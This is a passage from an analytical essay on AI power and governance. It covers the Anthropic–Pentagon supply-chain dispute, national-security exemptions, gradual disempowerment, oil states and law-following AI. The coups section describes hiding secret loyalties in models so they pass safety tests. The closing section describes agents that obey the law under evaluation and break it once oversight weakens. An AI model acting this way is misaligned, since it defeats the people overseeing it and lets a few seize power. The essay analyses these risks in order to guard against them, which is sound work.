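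New federal laws would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress. Public attention may also fade before officials write the technical details, such as how to test a model or which hazards count as severe. Few voters follow that work, and companies can send experts to every meeting.

Stigler thought preaching to regulators was useless. He wrote that the way to get a different commission was to change its political support and reward its members for something other than serving the industry. Kornbluh notes that the FTC's members now have less protection from political pressure, because the Supreme Court has let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. She proposes that Congress give a new AI regulator its own source of funding and let citizens and state attorneys general enforce the rules in court. A company that had persuaded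 the White House to drop a case could then still face one from any state.

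## Governments that set aside limits on their own use of AI

Every remedy for the power of AI companies relies at some point on a government to enforce it. But governments also use AI, in intelligence work and in war, and a government that breaks its own rules is much harder to punish than a company.

### Why a strong state's promise is hard to believe

A state can make a company as rich as OpenAI obey only if it has more power than the company. A state with that much power can also ignore its own rules. No higher authority within its borders can send the police to stop it, because the police work for the state. The state will therefore keep a promise to limit its own use of AI only as long as it wants to, unless breaking the promise would harm its interests in some other way.

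Sovereign override occurs when a state sets aside a limit on its own use of AI and no higher authority can enforce it. The same commitment problem made Anthropic's promise to pause hard to believe, although a court can fine a company.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt opened *Political Theology* (1922) with the claim that the sovereign is "he who decides on the exception". A constitution can require the government to respect certain rights except in an emergency, but it cannot list every emergency in advance, so somebody has to decide whether one exists and what to do about it. Schmitt concluded that whoever makes this decision holds the real power, regardless of the constitution's rules for normal times. In 1933, the German government used emergency powers to suspend civil liberties after the Reichstag fire, and Schmitt joined the Nazi party.

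Schmitt assumed that a single person or body makes the decision. A constitution can divide it, for example by letting a president declare an emergency, requiring parliament to renew it and allowing courts to review what officials do in the meantime. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful, and Truman gave the mills back. Truman commanded the army, so the Court could not have forced him to comply, but ignoring the ruling would have hurt him more than losing the mills.

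*Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), a study of English government finance by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, explains how such restraints can develop. The Stuart kings forced subjects to lend them money, repaid them late or not at all, and dismissed judges who obstructed them. In 1672 Charles II stopped most payments to the bankers who had lent to him. After the revolution of 1688, the king could not tax or borrow without Parliament's consent, and from 1701 he could no longer dismiss judges at will.

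Lenders responded to these changes. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s. A ruler might welcome limits that make it harder to break his promises, because lenders will then charge him less interest. Suppose lenders want an average return of 5% and would lose everything if the king defaulted. If the chance of default in a year is 8%, they must charge about 14%, because 0.92 × 1.14 is roughly 1.05. If the chance is 1%, they need to charge only about 6%.

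Later scholars have questioned how much the constitution achieved by itself. David Stasavage argued that lenders trusted the government mainly when the Whigs, the party many of them supported, were strong in Parliament. On this account, a parliament restrains the executive if its members want the government to keep its promise. A legislature whose majority owes its seats to the president may have all the formal powers it needs and still not use them.

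North and Weingast's answer also depends on what the ruler needs. English kings needed money from the people represented in Parliament, who could withhold it. A government that wants to use AI for surveillance may need little from the people it watches.

### Exclusions for national security

Governments often exempt themselves from rules on AI, so they don't have to break them. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act exempted only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. Member states' governments widened this exemption during the negotiations. Article 2 of the final Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so the exemption also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service.

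The word "exclusively" limits this exclusion. If a company sells the same face recognition system to an intelligence service and a police force, the Act covers the system, but not the intelligence service's own use of it. The Act also covers a military system if the police later borrow it. Such cases are hard to discover because intelligence services rarely publish what they use.

The EU treaties gave legislators a legal reason to exclude national security, because they leave it to each member state. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security, but that ruling constrains governments less when the law itself contains the exclusion.

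The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention applies to public authorities, but under Article 3 a country need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, and national defence is excluded altogether. National security activities should still respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions.

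That condition matters more in Europe than elsewhere, because people there can take their governments to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2021, the court found that Britain's bulk interception of communications, which the government had justified on national security grounds, had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body authorised the warrants. An exclusion from AI law therefore leaves older law in place, but judges must then apply general privacy provisions without the testing and documentation that the AI Act would require.

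Legislators can write narrower exceptions. The AI Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim, and normally requires a judge or independent authority to approve each use. In an urgent case, police may start first but must ask for approval within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. The police therefore don't have the final say on whether a case was urgent. The Act's exclusion for national security has no such procedure.

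### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also try to limit a government's use of AI through a contract, as Anthropic did with the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the most detailed account of what followed.

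American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon allowed much that its ordinary terms forbade, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

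That autumn, the two sides began discussing a new deployment on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not anticipated what AI could do for surveillance, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

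On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions on its use. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that treats a supplier as a danger to national security and allows the government to exclude it. Alternatively, he might treat Anthropic as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply.

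Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two laws. His under secretary, Emil Michael, had written the memo justifying them. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei draft contract language and said "I think we are very close here".

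Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to file in two courts because one of the laws sends all challenges to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March. On 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military supply during a war.

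### Two courts and two answers

On 27 August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on almost all its claims. The appeals court ruled against the company, two to one, on 25 September.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a supply-chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
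| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic have a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different laws. Congress wrote Section 3252 to address adversaries who might sabotage or subvert military systems. The 2018 Act covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or deny its use. The appeals court had to decide whether a supplier can manipulate a product openly, through the terms of its contract.

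CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority gave "manipulate" its dictionary meaning of skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and took "deny" to mean declining to allow something. Neither meaning requires bad intent. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, quotes the majority as asking "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

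Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the same list of verbs, in light of the law's history, as describing "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable. That would cover many ordinary software licences. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's words point to narrower threats than the dictionary does.

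The courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The motive matters because the government may stop buying from a company that rejects its terms, but the First Amendment forbids it to punish the company for criticism. Both courts reasoned from the timing. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the appeals court's reasoning that Anthropic had called for limits on AI for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when negotiations broke down. Lin pointed out that the restrictions had also been in place for years without trouble, and that the Pentagon had raised no security concern until the dispute became public.

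Timing alone cannot show whether the government excluded Anthropic for rejecting its terms or for criticising it, because Amodei's statement of 26 February did both. The burden of proof therefore mattered a great deal. Lin required Anthropic to show that its speech was a substantial motive, and then the government to prove that it would have done the same anyway. The appeals court looked for proof that the speech had caused the exclusion and did not find it.

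Lin had other evidence that the Pentagon wanted to punish Anthropic. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth announced a boycott that covered business unrelated to the military. Michael's email on 4 March is also hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage American forces. This evidence seems stronger than the appeals court's account suggests, at least for the broadest measures, but the majority reviewed only the narrower designation, for which a contractual motive is more plausible.

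The courts also described the technology differently. The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. In California, the government did not dispute evidence that the Pentagon tests each model before deploying it and that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down the model afterwards. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) emphasised instead that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude during training and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin discussed one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff had been using the commercial version and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

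At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. The government conceded in California that every other supplier's model is also a black box, so opacity alone cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. Opacity is a reason to exclude one supplier only if the Pentagon also distrusts that supplier, and its distrust of Anthropic came largely from the argument about the contract.

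Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. The California judgment stops most other agencies from carrying out the president's ban and removes the wider boycott. The government's lawyers had already backed away from that boycott, telling Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

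On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands in the meantime.

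### Should a supplier set military policy?

On one view, this was sovereign override, in which the government accepted two limits on its use of AI, found them inconvenient and used its power over the economy to escape them. It could have ended the contract and bought from another supplier, as Anthropic had offered to help it do. Lin concluded that the government had used "sovereign power, not contractual power" to make an example of the company. Other suppliers would have noticed that more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of working with it, and that the company expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures stood.

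On the other view, an elected government refused to let a private company set military policy. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over operations. Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The worry is reasonable. A commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will work, and nobody elected Amodei. Another company might forbid uses that most voters support.

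Amodei accepted in the February statement that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", so the two sides agreed on more than their language suggested. They disagreed about whether a supplier that stays out of individual operations may still rule out certain kinds of use from the start. Michael claimed that Anthropic also wanted a role in approving operations. The record before Lin shows a more limited proposal, in which, according to Michael, the Pentagon could call Anthropic to request an exception to one of the company's prohibitions. This would work poorly in a battle, but it is still an offer to relax a limit.

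The democratic argument that elected officials should set military policy justifies the Pentagon in refusing Anthropic's terms and buying from another supplier. Ordering private companies to stop unrelated business with Anthropic would need a different justification, because it does nothing to return military policy to elected officials.

The effect of the Pentagon's request for all *lawful* uses also depends on what the law forbids, and American surveillance law has well-known gaps. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's mobile phone location history from a phone company, but agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. The House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Analysts could once read only a small part of the data an agency bought, but AI removes that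 practical limit without any change in the law.

Autonomous weapons are subject to even less law. No federal statute bans them, and the main American restraint has been a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The version issued in 2023 requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons, but allows the deputy defence secretary to waive that review for urgent military need. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, so a promise to obey the law is a weak limit here.

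A contract with one supplier is also a weak limit, because the government can buy from another. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the concerns it had. Suppose four suppliers could do the work, and each had an 80% chance of refusing to help with mass surveillance. If they decided independently, all four would refuse only 41% of the time (0.8^4). That figure would be even lower if the government could punish refusal. Anthropic's restrictions could keep Claude out of such work, but only a law could bind the government whichever model it bought.

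Anthropic had some bargaining power. In April it announced Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and was soon discussing collaboration with the White House. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. This fits North and Weingast's account of the English kings, who restrained themselves partly because they needed something. But Anthropic's bargaining power protected the company more than the people its restrictions were meant to protect.

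### What courts can and cannot check

The case is evidence against the strongest form of the override argument. A single district judge blocked the president's order within a month, even though the president described the matter as one of national security. The administration obeyed the judge for more than five months before the final judgment, although the judge had no troops to enforce the ruling.

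The outcome of the same case depended largely on which court heard it and how far its judges deferred to the government. Lin said that courts owe the government deference on security but would not accept an "empty invocation of national security". The D.C. Circuit called for "more deference" on such questions and found "ample support" for the designation. Anthropic spent more than six months under the designation before the court found it lawful. A company with less money might have accepted Hegseth's terms immediately.

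The law on urgency gives the executive a further advantage. Under the 2018 Act, an agency head must normally notify a supplier and hear its reply before excluding it, but may postpone both steps by determining that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. This is a small-scale version of Schmitt's exception, because the official who wants to act also decides whether there is an emergency, and a court can review the decision only later. The appeals court held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest its exclusion. In the parallel case, Lin saw no urgency because the Pentagon continued to use Claude and to negotiate.

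Companies from a rival country have sometimes had more success with procedural challenges. Judges are more comfortable requiring the Pentagon to explain its decisions properly than telling it which companies to trust. According to Lin's order, the D.C. Circuit ruled in August for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The court found procedural errors but left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon corrected them. Another panel of the same court partly reversed a ruling against the drone maker DJI, also on the list, and sent the case back (Garcia, 2026).

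Neither ruling in Anthropic's case limits what the government does with AI. Judge Lin protected the company from punishment but expressly left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Neither court was asked to decide whether the government may use AI to watch Americans on a large scale.

It would be difficult to bring that question to court. Anthropic could sue because it knew what had happened to it and could show its losses, whereas a person under secret surveillance usually doesn't know about it and so can't show any harm. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged foreign intelligence surveillance, and the Supreme Court dismissed their case because they could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. Courts are therefore a better check on a government that publicly punishes an AI company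 than on one that secretly uses AI against its citizens. Before a court can consider secret use, somebody with access to the programme has to notice the problem.

### Federal attempts to displace state law

American states can do little to limit the federal government's own use of AI, because the Constitution does not let them regulate federal operations. They still matter because they have passed most of the country's binding rules for AI companies, including California's SB 53. The federal government has tried to override some of those rules.

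Congress has clear authority to override state AI laws. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can also reserve a whole subject for itself. It can set minimum rules and let states impose stricter ones, or it can bar stricter state rules. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, with no comparable federal rules to replace them. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that December through the annual defence bill and failed.

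President Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and to withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. He asked officials to draft a federal law that would displace state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

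An executive order can direct federal officials, but it cannot repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. It will probably argue that a state may not burden nationwide commerce. The Supreme Court weakened this argument in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though almost all of those pigs live in other states. Withholding money raises a separate problem, because Congress controls federal spending and the executive needs congressional authority to attach new conditions.

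There is a serious case for replacing state AI laws with a single federal law. Developers release the same model in all 50 states, and 50 sets of testing rules could cost a great deal without making the model any safer. But by September 2026, Trump opposed federal legislation as well, so removing the state laws would have left frontier developers with only voluntary commitments.

When Congress displaces state AI laws, it is ordinary lawmaking, and voters can punish the members who support it. The president's attempt is closer to sovereign override because it uses lawsuits and money to achieve what Congress had refused to enact. So far the law has limited that attempt, and SB 53 is still in force. The stronger federal legislation that Transformer expected after the midterm elections could put the states' powers at greater risk if it bars states from setting stricter rules.

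### Presidential control of agencies

Independent agencies used to provide a check inside the federal government. In 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that Congress could bar the president from dismissing a member of the Federal Trade Commission except for reasons such as neglect of duty. Like the English rule of 1701 on judges, this protection made officials freer to make unwelcome decisions because they could not lose their jobs for them.

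In February 2025, President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit major regulations to the White House for review and to follow the president's and attorney general's interpretation of the law. A month later, he fired two Federal Trade Commission members without alleging misconduct. The Supreme Court has since ended the protection against such firings at most independent agencies, though it had signalled in a May 2025 order that the Federal Reserve was different.

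Supporters of presidential control make an argument much like the Pentagon's. They say that because voters elect the president but not FTC commissioners, officials who exercise executive power should answer to someone the public can remove. The argument has some merit, and an independent agency can serve the industry it regulates just as a dependent one can. But the FTC is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and a president who can dismiss its members can press them to drop a case against a friendly company or pursue one against a critic. Even if the investigation is entirely justified, a company that has quarrelled with the White House will find that harder to believe.

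Presidential control matters most for the bodies that oversee the government itself. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to examine counterterrorism programmes, including secret ones, so it can review surveillance that an outsider could never prove in court. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, which left it with one member and unable to open new investigations.

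In the same week, he dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who look for waste and abuse inside federal departments. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. That September, federal judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, because he could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

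## Governments and firms that need people less

The inspectors general whom President Trump dismissed could look for abuses because they worked inside the government. Millions of other people also work there, and no president can dismiss them all, because somebody has to collect taxes, pay pensions and patrol the borders. AI may weaken that limit, because a government that can hand this work to machines will employ fewer people who might notice an abuse, report it or refuse to take part.

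*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies the same reasoning to whole societies. People steer governments and companies by voting and choosing what to buy, but these institutions also serve people because they cannot function without human labour. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters even more than voting, and that people overlook it "because we have never seen its absence". If AI does the work instead, elections and courts may survive while the people in power have less reason to heed them. Lobbying and slow lawmaking make it harder for a government to constrain AI on the public's behalf, and a government that no longer needed the public would also be less motivated to try.

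### What people can withhold

Workers can strike or resign, which gives them influence well beyond the workplace. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century, even as new machines were repeatedly introduced. Those machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could eventually compete with people at nearly every cognitive task, which would leave little other work to move to. A strike would then cost an employer little, and an industry that most people refuse to work in could use AI instead. Workers' influence may start to decline before AI can do their jobs, because few people will spend years training for work that a machine may soon take over.

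*Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. Those teams would still include people who could refuse an order, though probably fewer of them.

Customers lose influence when they lose their wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, so companies have to make things that ordinary people want. If businesses run by AI did most of the buying, a consumer boycott would hurt companies less, and they would have less reason to respond to what households prefer.

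Governments could also depend less on workers for tax revenue. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40, and the government taxes all income at 30%. It collects 30 units, 18 of them from wages. AI then triples total income to 300 while wages stay at 60. Workers are no poorer, but the government now collects 90 units, of which 18 come from wages. The share of its revenue that comes from wages has fallen from 60% to 20%.

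Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live as well as before, or better, but they lose influence over what the economy and the state do. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Officials use their own judgement when they apply the law, and some decline to apply it cruelly. Soldiers and police can do more to restrain a government. If it mistreats the population from which it recruits its army, the soldiers may disobey or stand aside while others overthrow it. Autonomous weapons would weaken this check, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it begins.

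### How the losses reinforce one another

People who lose their bargaining power at work could still vote to tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues think such remedies may solve the economic problem only by giving the state power over the people it pays. Citizens would depend on the state for their income, while the state, funded by taxes on AI, would no longer depend on their work.

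They expect something similar in culture, by which they mean ideas and values as well as art. Ideas used to spread only through people, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such an ideology. A government could regulate what AI tells people, but that would give it more control over what they know about the government. Companies can also use their profits from AI to influence politicians and public opinion, as tobacco companies did with their profits for decades, and win rules that let them automate more.

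Losses of economic and political influence can reinforce each other and still level off. Suppose each point of economic influence people lose leads to the loss of half a point of political influence, and vice versa. An initial loss of 10 economic points removes 5 political points, which removes another 2.5 economic points, and so on. The losses shrink at each step and total about 13 economic points and 7 political points. If each lost point removed a full point of the other kind, the losses would continue until people had no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how strong these links are, although their conclusion depends on it.

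Some effects of AI development also work in people's favour. Anger at data centres has already won concessions from AI companies, and the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November midterm elections. Losing a job can make someone a more determined voter. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted. A society in which most people were losing income and influence might not stay stable enough to keep building data centres.

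### Coups that need few people

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone intending it. Managers and ministers replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better, and people lose influence as a side effect. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines a faster danger, in which a small group or even one person deliberately uses AI to seize power.

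Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. One commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the legislators out. The troops did not, and 190 legislators voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after the declaration.

Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each of whom has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, there is only a 12% chance that all 20 obey (0.9^20). Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but a plotter still has to worry about each one. Twenty copies of the same AI model would probably all make the same decision, so a plotter who knew that the model would obey could count on all of them.

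Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model, which would pass its safety tests and act on that loyalty once an army had deployed it. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, hack opponents and design weapons. The researchers recommend that independent experts audit models for hidden loyalties, that several groups share access to the strongest systems, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier.

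The first route requires machines that can do a soldier's physical work, which armies will probably automate more slowly than office work. But gradual automation could make a coup easier even if nobody was planning one at the time. If generals automated a headquarters to save money, anyone who later plotted a coup would have fewer people there to persuade.

### Governments that live on oil

No country yet lives mainly on income from AI. The closest comparison is with rentier states, whose governments get much of their money from sources such as oil exports rather than from taxing their people. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the tokens that AI models process, uses this comparison to warn that governments could stop caring about citizens' needs. The paper's claim that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is exaggerated. Gulf governments have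 mostly given their citizens public jobs and cheap services but little say in politics, which is closer to relative disempowerment.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested the connection between oil and democracy with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. It compared each country's fuel exports, as a share of its economy, with its score on a ten-point democracy scale five years later. The analysis allowed for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and how democratic the country already was. A rise of one standard deviation in oil exports went with a score 0.49 points lower. A country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ more people and bring governments less money, had no such effect.

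Low taxes seemed to be part of the explanation. Governments that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. But the effect of taxes faded within two or three years, so the exchange of taxation for representation explains only a modest part of the result. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, but did not employ more soldiers relative to their workforce.

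Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used country fixed effects, which in practice compare each country only with its own past. This is a serious weakness because countries differ in many lasting ways that a researcher cannot measure. If weak courts kept a country from both developing other industries and becoming democratic, a comparison with other countries would wrongly attribute its lack of democracy to oil.

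In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tested whether resource income makes countries less democratic by following them over time, with data going back to 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight became less democratic as resource income rose. In 19, democracy and resource income rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. In a broader test of 163 countries, higher oil income went with slightly more democracy.

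Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using the same data. They pointed out that Haber and Menaldo had looked at whether the 53 countries became more democratic, but not at whether similar countries without resources did better. They also argued that the effect of oil had changed. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974. Dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 those without oil did so more than twice as often.

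Ross was defending his own earlier finding, but this result is stronger because it holds with country fixed effects. The effect is still small. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984. They also cite studies finding that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on existing democracies. Norway, for example, became rich from oil without becoming less democratic.

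*Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships were more likely, not less, to become democracies if they had oil. He argues that rich people fear democracy less when oil pays for public services, because voters then have less reason to tax them. Income from AI could likewise reduce rich people's fear of democracy in very unequal countries.

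The oil evidence makes it plausible that AI income would help an existing dictatorship last, but gives little reason to expect it to destroy an established democracy. It also suggests that the effect depends on who receives the money. If AI companies keep most of their profits, governments will be more like the oil states of the 1950s, which had to bargain with powerful foreign firms, than those of the 1980s. *Position* recommends that governments tax AI early, while they still have a reason to please voters, but such a tax would give them income that does not depend on their citizens' work.

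A legislature could reduce that danger by promising the money to citizens. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could, so such a promise needs more protection than an ordinary statute gives.

Oil is an incomplete test because, although oil revenue can replace taxes, an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and guard its palaces. If AI replaced those workers too, a government could depend on its people less than any oil state has.

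### Voters who do not work

Pensioners are a good reason to doubt that political influence depends on labour. Most have stopped working and they are too old for military service, yet few politicians in rich democracies dare to cut their pensions. Since 2011, Britain has usually raised its state pension each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth or 2.5%. Pensioners have this influence because they vote in large numbers.

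Courts can also protect people who have little economic power. From 2016, the Australian agency now called Services Australia used an automated system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to accuse welfare recipients of having been overpaid. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 such cases a year. The new system sent out as many as 20,000 notices a week, many of them wrong, without the officials who might have caught the errors. In 2019 a welfare recipient won a federal court declaration that one of these debts was unlawful, and the government later refunded or cancelled more than A$1 billion in debts.

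This reply assumes that someone will carry out what voters and judges decide. Australian officials obeyed the court. South Korea's legislators could end martial law because the soldiers outside did not stop the vote. Pensioners, too, have voted only in countries where other people, including their own children, did the work that kept the country running. Their example shows that a group can keep its influence after it stops working, but not what would happen if almost everybody stopped.

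### Rivals who need support

Powerful people also compete with one another, and the weaker side may look for allies among the public. In 1867, a Conservative government trying to outmanoeuvre the Liberals expanded the electorate in England and Wales from about one million men to two million. Fear of unrest probably also contributed to the reform, since a crowd demanding the vote had broken into Hyde Park the summer before.

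Politicians courted the new voters because elections decided who governed. If power struggles depended more on computing power or autonomous weapons, rivals would court the owners of data centres and arms factories instead. Competition among elites therefore protects the public only while the number of supporters affects who wins. Elections give that number its importance, which is a reason to put protecting the way votes are counted ahead of most other concerns.

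### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI replaces people who might have refused an unlawful order, developers could build it to refuse as well. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts. Unlike an agent that was only loyal, a law-following agent would refuse to help its user commit crimes. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents will obey the law, even when someone instructs them not to, before giving them any official power.

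The proposal would give AI agents legal duties without the rights of a person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares this with Spanish law, which recognises entities that have no legal personality. In Spain, for example, an inheritance that nobody has yet accepted can owe tax. A similar rule could have let an Australian court treat the break-in at the Medicare portal as the agent's own breach of the law, although someone else would still have had to pay for it.

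Twenty copies of a model that reliably refused to storm a parliament would be a stronger check than twenty commanders who would each probably obey. Such a model should also suit an honest government. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses of Claude, and a model that refused only unlawful orders would meet that demand.

A leader who controls the legislature can make an abuse lawful, and an AI agent that follows the law would then assist with it, whereas human officials sometimes refuse lawful orders they find monstrous. The agent would also have to interpret the law under pressure. South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it, so it was fairly clear that stopping that vote was illegal. Even so, an AI soldier would have had to decide that night, while the Constitutional Court took until April 2025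 to rule on Yoon's conduct and remove him from office.

The technical assumption is harder to defend. Hernandez Delgado accepts the legal idea but warns of agents that obey the law during an evaluation and break it once oversight weakens. This is difficult to rule out because models can recognise tests. Even a model that passed honestly would offer no protection if a president could replace it with one trained to obey him, so someone outside his control would have to approve the replacement. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account only a first step.

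### Early signs

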